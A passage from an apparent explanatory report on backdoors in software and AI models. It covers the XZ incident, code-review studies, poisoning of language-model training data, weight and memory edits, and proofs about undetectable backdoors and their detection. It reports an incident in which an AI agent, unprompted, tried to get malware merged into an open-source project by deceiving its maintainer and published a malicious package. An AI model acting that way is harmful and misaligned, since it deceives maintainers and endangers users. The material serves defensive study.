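The hidden files came from a trusted account that had contributed to XZ for more than two years and had become a maintainer. In the warning, Freund argued that the account's owner was probably involved. A break-in to the owner's computer seemed less likely, because the owner had been discussing "fixes" for the backdoor's side effects on several mailing lists. Delalande (2024) quoted this argument in a reply the same day and hoped that recent changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would get extra scrutiny if they involved the same person. Reviewers tend to read a newcomer's first change more closely than a colleague's hundredth. In a small project, a maintainer may be able to publish a release that nobody else has read. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes requiring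 several people to approve each component, so that an attacker would at least have to deceive more than one person.

### A malicious change that a maintainer refused

In July 2026, an AI agent with no such record tried and failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated network, and had given them open internet access and switched off the model developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malware to the project and tried to get it approved through deception. Nobody had told it to do this, and the project was unconnected to the test.

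A bystander on GitHub recognised malicious instructions in a related discussion, ran the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer, as Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test*. The agent replaced the malicious part more than once, and each version drew objections in the public discussion, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The maintainer concluded that the proposal contained malware and closed it. The code never entered the project, and AISI found no resulting harm.

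Review worked here, but AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. The bystander also ran the code somewhere safe, which goes beyond reading the diff. One refusal doesn't show how often other maintainers would notice a planted change. Gooding warns that an agent can fabricate the signals maintainers use to judge a stranger's contribution, such as contributor history and other users' comments, and could try many projects at once.

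AISI is still unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic disclosed, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it didn't need a maintainer's approval. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it.

### Flaws that look like honest mistakes

A planted change can look like an honest mistake. Programmers often forget a check or use an outdated encryption method, so an attacker who does either deliberately can hope that reviewers overlook it, and can apologise and correct it if they don't. A program that secretly downloads malware has no such innocent explanation once someone notices it.

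*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) measured how often reviewers notice security flaws. The researchers asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a code change with two known types of weakness. The code exposed sensitive information through an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break quickly. Of the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, one (3%) noticed the error message flaw and seven (21%) noticed the use of MD5. Of the 117 who were asked to look for security problems, about 46% found the first flaw and about 62% found the second. Security checklists brought no further improvement, even when tailored to the flaws in the code.

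The paper describes reviewers with instructions as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but the eightfold increase is in the odds. Across both flaws, the share that reviewers found rose from 12% without instructions to 54% with them, a factor of about four and a half. Some of those who missed the flaws said they had concentrated on other things, such as readability. Three reviewers without instructions didn't consider finding the MD5 flaw their responsibility.

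Some reviewers miss a security flaw even after being told there is one. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which 146 people reviewed a change that failed to check what users typed in. The researchers then told them that the code contained a security flaw, without naming it, and let them look again. Sixty of them still didn't find it. The paper also cites a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

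These percentages don't carry over directly to real projects. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and in the 2022 experiment more than two-thirds of those who opened the page left before finishing. Maintainers know their code better and have more at stake. But an attacker would try to disguise the flaws, and the researchers didn't. The effect of the instructions is more reliable than the percentages, because reviewers read the same code whether or not they received the instructions. This effect suggests that ordinary review misses many flaws that the same people could find if they were looking.

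### More code than people can read

AI has made code much faster to write, but somebody still has to check it. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read the extra lines.

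In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic calls review a bottleneck and says customers report that many changes are skimmed rather than read closely. Its tool uses a team of AI agents to comment on each proposed change, and a person still decides whether to approve it. The share of changes at Anthropic that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. Anthropic also found that AI review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures.

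Anthropic sells this tool. The bugs it counted were ordinary, so its figures don't measure how often the agents would catch a flaw that someone designed to escape them. If a company uses the same model to write and review its code, a planted change in that model could affect both jobs.

Not every team reports the same strain. At Trellis (2026), output grew by 55% after its programmers took up AI coding tools, while review comments grew by only about 19%. Trellis concludes that the review burden per unit of code fell. That may be right, but reviewers who read less closely would also leave fewer comments on the same amount of code.

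### Automated searches for backdoors

Grabowski and colleagues planted backdoors in several open-source network programs and tested whether AI agents could find them in the compiled files, without the source code. The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks, although a skilled person could have found these backdoors fairly easily. In one failure, the model found the function that ran an attacker's commands but dismissed it as a normal feature without checking where the commands came from.

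The models also reported problems in clean programs 28% of the time. At that rate, a search of 10,000 clean programs would produce 2,800 false reports, and someone would have to investigate each one. Grabowski and colleagues want a rate below 0.001%, or one in 100,000, because most software is safe.

Some models have since done better on false alarms. In a later ranking, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% with a false alarm rate of 17%. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, too few to establish a false alarm rate anywhere near one in 100,000. The ranking leaves out the stronger models released later in 2026, so 49% probably understates what AI can do now. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities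 in important software within a few weeks, though these were not planted backdoors.

A tool that uses no AI model raised far fewer false alarms, though on a different task. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) built LILY, which compares a new version of a program with the previous one. It runs the new version for ten minutes on automatically varied inputs, a technique called fuzzing, and records what kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. LILY raises an alarm only if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't produce from the same input.

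One test case was a real 2011 backdoor in the file server vsFTPd. It gave an attacker control of the machine when someone entered a username containing a smiley. The new release differed from the old one by 1,407 lines, and LILY narrowed these to seven for a person to read. Across 13 programs, LILY caught backdoors in 90% of runs on single changes and 83% on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless changes and 4.3% on harmless releases.

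LILY can only detect a backdoor that runs during the test, and on average the tests could reach only about 32% of the changed lines. It may also miss a planted flaw that resembles an honest mistake, if the flaw doesn't alter the program's requests to the operating system. Kokkonis and colleagues calculate that LILY could have stopped the attacks on vsFTPd, the file server ProFTPD and the programming language PHP. They don't claim this for XZ, whose backdoor ran only after a cryptographic check that varied inputs would almost never pass. The attackers had also already switched off the project's automatic fuzzing.

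## How can a hidden behaviour be stored in a model's weights?

Code reviewers and tools such as LILY examine programs, but most of a downloaded AI model is not a program. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and alter, usually comes as a folder with several kinds of file. A planted change could be in any of them, and a check that works on one kind may be useless on another.

Some of the files can run code. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) separates tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. The code may be a small program that the model needs to run, or it may be inside the weight file, if the file uses an older format that allows this. Malicious code in either place works like the malware in the npm packages, and can steal passwords before the model answers any questions. A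 malware scanner can look for it. Newer formats store only numbers, so the weight file is safe to open, but the accompanying program can still contain malicious code.

The folder also contains settings and a chat template, which arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into the layout the model expects. A template can add its own text, sometimes only under certain conditions, so it can hold a backdoor. Anyone can read the template, but a malware scanner is unlikely to flag an ordinary English sentence in it.

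The weights make up nearly all of a model download. A malware scanner looks for harmful instructions, and weights are only numbers. If a backdoored model outputs a command for an agent to download malware, that command did not appear anywhere in the downloaded files, because the model generates it like any other text. A scan that finds no malware in the weights is therefore correct, but it doesn't show how the model will behave.

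### How training data plants a behaviour

In pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct token becomes more likely. A model that has been trained on many texts in which "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" will tend to write "Paris" after that phrase.

Data poisoning uses the same process. The attacker publishes texts in which a chosen trigger comes before the output the attacker wants, and the model learns this association like any other. If the trigger appears almost nowhere else, training on clean texts probably does little to weaken the association. Nobody has to edit the weights by hand, and the training program works as intended.

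Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, and larger models would require more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need that much.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power, but some of the smaller models received half or double that. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the text, and trained each combination of model size, text amount and number of poisoned documents three times.

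The planted behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger, was harmless. The model learned it from poisoned documents that began like ordinary text, then gave the trigger and continued with random gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without post-training. They gave each model 300 test prompts and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded.

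The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset) to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack; the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

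Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, since a larger dataset gives attackers more places to put the same number of poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size. But the experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably far bigger. Nobody appears to have published a larger pre-training test since. Matsuoka adds that writing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data.

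### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later planted a more dangerous behaviour in smaller models. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download a program from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker in this experiment could only publish text on the web and knew nothing about how the developer would train the model.

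One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could appear naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the attacker wouldn't need to place them there. The largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts with such a path, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. All three were trained on the same amount of text, so model size probably explains the difference. On ordinary prompts the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

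The backdoor rarely worked right after pre-training, because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It began to work once clean post-training taught them that format, so a developer who tested only the pre-trained checkpoint could have missed it.

A rare string of characters worked much less well as a trigger, with 10.5% success in the largest model. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, success fell to 1.4%. That was ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues had needed, but they were shorter, so the total amount of text was similar, at roughly 500,000 tokens. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. Still, 250 documents are evidently not enough for every behaviour an attacker might want.

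Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as an apparent software note, were far more effective than imitation conversations that demonstrated it (92.7% against 3.2% for the file-path trigger). This makes filtering harder, because a filter that searches for suspicious conversations would miss the prose.

Larger models are not more vulnerable in every experiment. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether comments planted in public discussions could make models prefer one named entity to another, a bias that needs no trigger. After pre-training, the effect was roughly the same at every size from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, but they studied different behaviours and used different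 training, so it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity also depends on how far through training it is. Size alone is therefore an unreliable basis for predicting how vulnerable a frontier model would be.

### How accurate would a filter have to be?

Developers filter their training data, so poisoned documents have to get past the filter. Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to estimate how good a filter would need to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters that learns from 100 trillion tokens, and assume 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 tokens in total. If the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, one poisoned token in a thousand gets through. The attacker must then supply about 287 million tokens for 287,500 to survive.

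| Poisoned text caught | Documents the attacker must supply | Tokens | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 28.75 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287.5 million | 0.00029% |

Even with the better filter, the poison would be a tiny part of the data. But this estimate assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model about 385 times as large as the biggest one tested. It also assumes shorter documents than those of Souly and colleagues, which averaged 1,680 tokens. Using that average would raise the last total to 420 million tokens.

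The attacker's workload matters as well as the share of the data. If the attacker has to write and place 250,000 documents instead of 250, the filter has made the work a thousand times greater. But this calculation assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently. Documents written for the same purpose tend to resemble each other, so a filter might catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An attacker who knows how the filter works can write documents that pass it, which is why Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret.

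The calculation also leaves out false alarms, as they acknowledge. Wrongly discarding 1% of the clean text would remove a trillion tokens in this example, so a developer can't simply make the filter stricter until nothing harmful gets through.

### Retraining a finished model

An attacker who publishes poisoned text on the web depends on a developer collecting it. The attacker can get a more predictable result by downloading a finished model, training a backdoor into it and offering the altered copy to others.

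The security company AISLE tried this on five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 billion to about 120 billion parameters. Mada reports in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that the altered models repaired faulty code correctly, but when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, they also inserted a harmless line that prints "Hacked". All five models inserted the line in all 613 tests with kernel code and in none of the 328 tests with other code. The training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model and required no access to any developer's systems.

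The models recognised the Linux kernel from its file names and style, not from a particular word, and ignored similar code from other operating systems. The coding model in the 2028 story recognised American projects in a similar way. A defender therefore can't find such a trigger by searching the input for a secret phrase. However, most of the kernel prompts in the test came from only four files that the models hadn't seen in training. A reviewer would also probably question a line that prints "Hacked", so a real attacker would want a less obvious flaw, and the experiment didn't measure how reliably a model could produce one. Mada's employer also sells protection against such models.

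A backdoor's trigger can be the length of the input rather than its content. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes one such attack, MetaBackdoor, from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo. The attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data, and as few as 90 poisoned examples were enough. In one demonstration, once the conversation had passed 700 tokens, the model tried to send it out by email in 75% of trials. A content filter does not detect the trigger because every word is ordinary. A user could activate the backdoor by accident just by continuing to talk.

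Coding agents are an obvious target because they can run the code they write. Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead such agents to run an attacker's code. A developer who carefully checks one but takes the other from a stranger is still exposed.

### Editing a few neurons

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing selected weights directly. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and other Microsoft researchers call their version Lazarus. A network contains neurons, small units that each add something to the model's next prediction. Some are dormant, so removing them hardly changes the predictions on normal text. The researchers altered a few dormant neurons so that each would push the model towards one piece of a chosen command when the trigger appeared.

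Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for operating computers, in the main test of *Lazare, veni foras*. The altered model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. The edit was less reliable on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, although the paper describes that model as "equally vulnerable". The edit succeeded in 51% of cases when the researchers prepared it with 23 examples, and in 83.7% when they used about 2,400. The technique also worked on Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT.

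So few neurons can produce only a short command, but that command can download a program of any length, which then runs with all the agent's permissions. The harm depends more on what the user allows the agent to do than on how many weights the attacker changed.

The attacker must be able to modify the weight file before someone deploys it, but doesn't need to control the agent's software or system prompt. Someone who uploads a model to a public site has this access, and so does an employee or intruder who can write to a developer's storage. AI may now supply much of the expertise. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, found the central idea on its own in February 2026, and the researchers spent the following months testing it and developing defences. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft hasn't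 seen attackers use the technique.

### Editing a memory component

Some newer models include a large table of learned values, which the model looks up based on the words in the input. A second set of weights controls how much each value affects the output. Together, these parts form a memory that can be stored and loaded separately from the rest of the model. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether an attacker could put a whole backdoor into this memory without changing the rest of the model, which the paper calls the backbone.

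They tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters, and changed only the weights that control the use of the table. These almost 33 million weights made up 0.019% of the model. With the trigger, the altered model gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the requests in one standard test set and 64.0% in another. Without it, the rates were 0.9% and zero. The trigger had little effect on the original model, which gave harmful answers to 3.5% of the requests in the first set and none in the second. The attacker needs a downloadable copy of the weights and a way to get others to use the altered version.

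These success rates are well below the 98.8% that Lazarus reached on the Nvidia model, but the tasks aren't comparable. Success on the Nvidia model only required a fixed command to appear, while the Qwen model had to override its safety training and write a useful answer to each of many different requests. The test sets were small, with 115 and 50 requests.

To test whether the memory carried the backdoor, Fogel and colleagues ran a separate experiment on a tiny model with 14.2 million parameters. The attack succeeded in 96.6% of cases. When they replaced the values retrieved from memory with those of a clean model, success fell to 0.15%, although the trigger was still in the input. In this model, at least, the backdoor depended on the memory, so someone who verified only the backbone would have found nothing wrong.

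### Are edited weights easy to detect?

Banerjee and Aarne expect direct edits to stand out against the saved checkpoints. This is right for crude damage such as random noise, which sharply raises the model's prediction errors. But Lazarus avoids such a rise. The edited Qwen model scored close to the original on tests of mathematics and computer tasks, so a developer who watched only its scores would have had little reason for concern.

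A trusted copy of the original makes detection much easier. A checksum is a short code calculated from the whole file, and it changes if any weight changes. Fogel and colleagues built a tool that compares a model's files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the clean Qwen model and rejected the altered one. The list has to cover every part of the model, because their attack left the memory table untouched. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend checksums to guard against model swaps. Users still have to decide how far to trust the signed list.

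Checksums are less useful when a model is supposed to differ from the original. Many people download a version that someone else has compressed or fine-tuned, and its checksum will never match the original's, even if the maker was honest. The user then has to compare the weights and decide which differences are suspicious. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports Microsoft's advice that legitimate training changes many weights a little, whereas implanting a neuron makes large changes in a few places. Checking for this pattern should help against Lazarus. It would probably help less against backdoors like Mada's, which come from ordinary fine-tuning and may change the weights in much the same way as any other fine-tuning.

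Without a copy of the original, defenders have to judge a model's weights with nothing to compare them to. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) says that advanced AI agents can identify the abnormal edits. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector built by an AI agent, which flagged 91.4% of the edited models but also 9.7% of the clean ones. If a website hosted 1,000 models and ten contained such an edit, the detector would flag about nine of the ten, along with about 96 clean models, and someone would have to investigate them all.

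Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. The 91.4% also applies to the type of edits the researchers had made themselves. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the company Exabeam, objected in ITPro that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attack designed to evade it. Some specially constructed backdoors provably limit what a test can find.

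A developer has the original weights, so it should be better able to check for tampering than someone who downloads a model. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed copy to compare them with. Saving the weights at every step would allow a later investigation, but would take an enormous amount of storage. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly, much like reproducible builds for software.

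Comparing a copy with the developer's original also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original. If poisoned data planted the backdoor during pre-training, every unaltered copy would contain it and still match. A valid signature would confirm only that nobody had changed the file since it was signed.

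## Can a backdoor be proved undetectable?

A tester who has no clean copy of a model for comparison can only examine the model itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no practical examination would reveal a backdoor. Their proofs depend on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company may have built the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, gets it approved. The company could then sell approvals to applicants. Kim said in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that such backdoors escape today's detection methods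 and "even ones that could be developed in the future". The scope of this claim depends on what "undetectable" means.

### The definition

The definition compares two ways of training. An honest procedure produces a model h. A dishonest one produces an altered model h′ and a secret key that activates its backdoor. A tester receives one model without knowing which procedure made it, and runs a test A that outputs 1 for "altered" or 0 for "honest". The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies this inequality:

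|Pr[A(h′) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ ε(n)

Pr[A(h′) = 1] is the probability that the test flags an altered model, and Pr[A(h) = 1] is the probability that it flags an honest one by mistake. The test's advantage is the absolute difference between the two. A test that flags 60% of altered models and 60% of honest ones has an advantage of zero, even though it catches most of the altered ones.

The security parameter n sets the size of the problem, for example through the length of the secret key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The limit ε(n) must be negligible, meaning that as n grows it eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, and at n = 100 it is less than one in 10³⁰.

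The definition describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't show how hard detection would be for a model of a given size. Working that out requires a separate estimate of how quickly the best algorithms can solve the underlying mathematical problem.

In the black-box version of the definition, the tester can only send inputs to the model and look at the answers. In the white-box version, the tester receives a complete description of the model, including every weight. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because a tester who has the weights can also query the model.

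### A backdoor that needs a signature

A digital signature scheme uses two keys. The owner of the secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the public verification key. Without the signing key, nobody can produce a valid new signature in a reasonable time. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

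Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a signature check alongside any classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model with the answer the planter wants. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

The altered model therefore differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, which the scheme makes infeasible. The bank could test as many applications as it has the computing power to run and still have practically no chance of activating the backdoor. Even someone who has seen activated applications can't use them to make new ones.

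The proof of undetectability covers only testers who query the model. A tester who can look inside it may notice the signature check, which the construction doesn't disguise. But the model contains only the public key, so even a tester who reads all of it can't work out an activating input. The bank's engineers might discover the backdoor and reject the model without learning which applications would have set it off.

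### Backdoors in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues use two simple kinds of network to hide a backdoor from white-box testers. Both contain random numbers that training does not change. In the first, called random Fourier features, the program draws these numbers from a bell curve and uses them to convert each input into a list of features, each the cosine of a weighted sum of the input. The program then learns how much each feature should count, and the sign of the total decides the answer.

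Suppose a loan application has the features −0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, with learned weights of 1, 2 and 1. The weighted total is −0.7, so the model refuses the loan. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution, which depends on the secret key. Adding the key to any input then reverses the sign of almost every feature. The total becomes about 0.7, and the model approves the loan. The trainer runs the rest of the program exactly as the bank specified, on the bank's data.

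The altered random numbers bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers along one secret direction and look ordinary in the other directions, a pattern known as "Gaussian pancakes". Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient test for the backdoor could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, such as estimating the shortest distance between two points of the grid. Cryptographers believe that these problems are hard even for quantum computers and have built encryption methods on that belief. If they are right, an efficient test would do almost no better than guessing, even with access to all the weights, the training data and the random numbers themselves.

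The second kind of network replaces the cosine with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Its secret direction is one along which the random numbers vary by an unusual amount. Finding this direction is a case of "sparse PCA", the search for a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. The proof assumes that a related puzzle, the planted clique problem, is hard. In that puzzle, the solver has to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

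The tampering is well hidden in both results, but the first gives the planter less power than it seems to. Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can get the key by subtracting one version from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the random Fourier features version, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the key does. A skilled stranger could therefore manipulate the bank's model as well as the company that trained it could.

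The construction was also fairly easy to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) wrote it with two standard numerical libraries, and their statistical tests detected no difference between altered and clean models. Most of these tests used an approximation of the secret distribution, and the researchers did not try to reproduce the hardness proof. The failure of a few standard tests is weak evidence that every test would fail. The study provides better evidence about the effort involved, and suggests that a planter would not need specialised cryptographic software.

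### Testers with unlimited computing power

The 2022 results leave open the possibility that a slow enough test would succeed. Bogdanov and colleagues limit how well even slow tests can do. They use total variation distance, which measures the largest advantage any test could achieve, however long it runs.

The proof covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions. The first layer must consist of random numbers drawn from a bell curve that stay fixed during training, and must compress the input, for example from a million numbers to a thousand. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too unevenly. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel brightness values.

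If the first layer compresses N numbers to M, the total variation distance is at most about √(M/N), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. If it compresses a million numbers to a thousand, this bound is about 0.03. A tester who is equally likely to receive an altered or an honest model could then identify which it is at most about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

This small advantage is not negligible under the 2022 definition, because √(M/N) shrinks too slowly. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a quick test that achieves roughly this advantage by adding up the squares of the first layer's weights. The 2026 result is stronger than the 2022 one because it covers every possible test, but it allows the tester a slightly better chance.

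Adding this backdoor's key to any input barely changes the model's output. The planter can't choose what that output is, but could make a system that compares images by their outputs treat two different images as a match. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one pair of inputs with outputs this close together.

Honestly trained models of this kind almost certainly contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The planter, by contrast, knows where one is. A tester with unlimited computing power could find a pair by trying every possibility, but finding one would not show that anyone had tampered with the model. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a developer shows that it trained the model by revealing the key or proving that it has one.

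In a small demonstration, they trained a network on 60,000 greyscale images of clothing, with a fixed first layer that compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output was right about 89% of the time, so the three conditions did not make the network useless. In separate tests on single layers, the key brought outputs roughly 200 to 400 million times closer together than three other search methods could.

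The theorem guarantees little at this size, because √(M/N) is about 0.57 when M = 256 and N = 784, which would leave plenty of room for a successful test. Bogdanov and colleagues did not calculate the actual distance for their network. They acknowledge that altered and unaltered models are no longer statistically indistinguishable when the backdoor is as strong as in the search tests. They think it plausible that only impractically slow tests could tell the two apart, but they haven't proved it.

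### Catching the trigger in use

A monitor that watches a model at work has a clue that earlier testers lack, because at some point it sees the activating input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this clue is enough. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f, which answers yes or no, and a distribution of normal inputs.
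2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds an altered function that gives a different answer to the trigger and disagrees with f on at most a small share ε of normal inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which. The defender can inspect the whole function.

If computing power is unlimited, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the set of functions from which the attacker may choose. The VC dimension measures how flexible these functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains every possible combination of yes and no answers.

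To check a suspicious input, the defender collects a sample of the function's answers, trains a fresh function on them and compares the two functions' answers on that input. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch this way because a very rare one will probably not appear in the sample, so the fresh function gives the original answer and the mismatch exposes the trigger. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. For a network with billions of weights, the VC dimension is probably so large that the guarantee would apply only to extremely rare backdoors.

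In practice, the defender's computing power is limited, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence still exists for any set of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also show that defending a decision tree can be much faster than learning one. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs many questions to single them out. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input went through unusually many questions.

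No efficient defence works in general for circuits of any practical size, which can represent almost any program. The proof of this assumes that one-way functions exist and that "indistinguishability obfuscation" is possible, which means scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from.

In the game, the attacker must use a randomly chosen trigger, which is unrealistic. The successful defences depend on this restriction and might fail against an attacker who chooses the trigger. The restriction doesn't weaken the impossibility result, because the attacker wins despite it. However, Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who knew the secret number used to build their undetectable example could easily spot the trigger. They suggest that access to the whole training process may also help defenders.

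### Triggers learned from poisoned data

An attacker who can only poison training data may be unable to get this kind of cryptographic protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) analyses attacks in which the model can learn the rule for recognising triggers only from training examples labelled by whether they receive the malicious response. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's own training fails as well.

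Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as triggers. An easy rule depended on one secret position in the list. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. With a hard rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, attacker and defender both stayed near 50%, no better than guessing.

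The defender in this argument already has examples of the trigger, but a developer who only suspects a backdoor usually has none. In another experiment, an existing search tool found usable examples for the simpler triggers, but Kaneko had told the tool which malicious response to look for. The argument also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all. It does not cover attackers who use a secret key to design the training inputs themselves.

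### How much of this applies to real systems?

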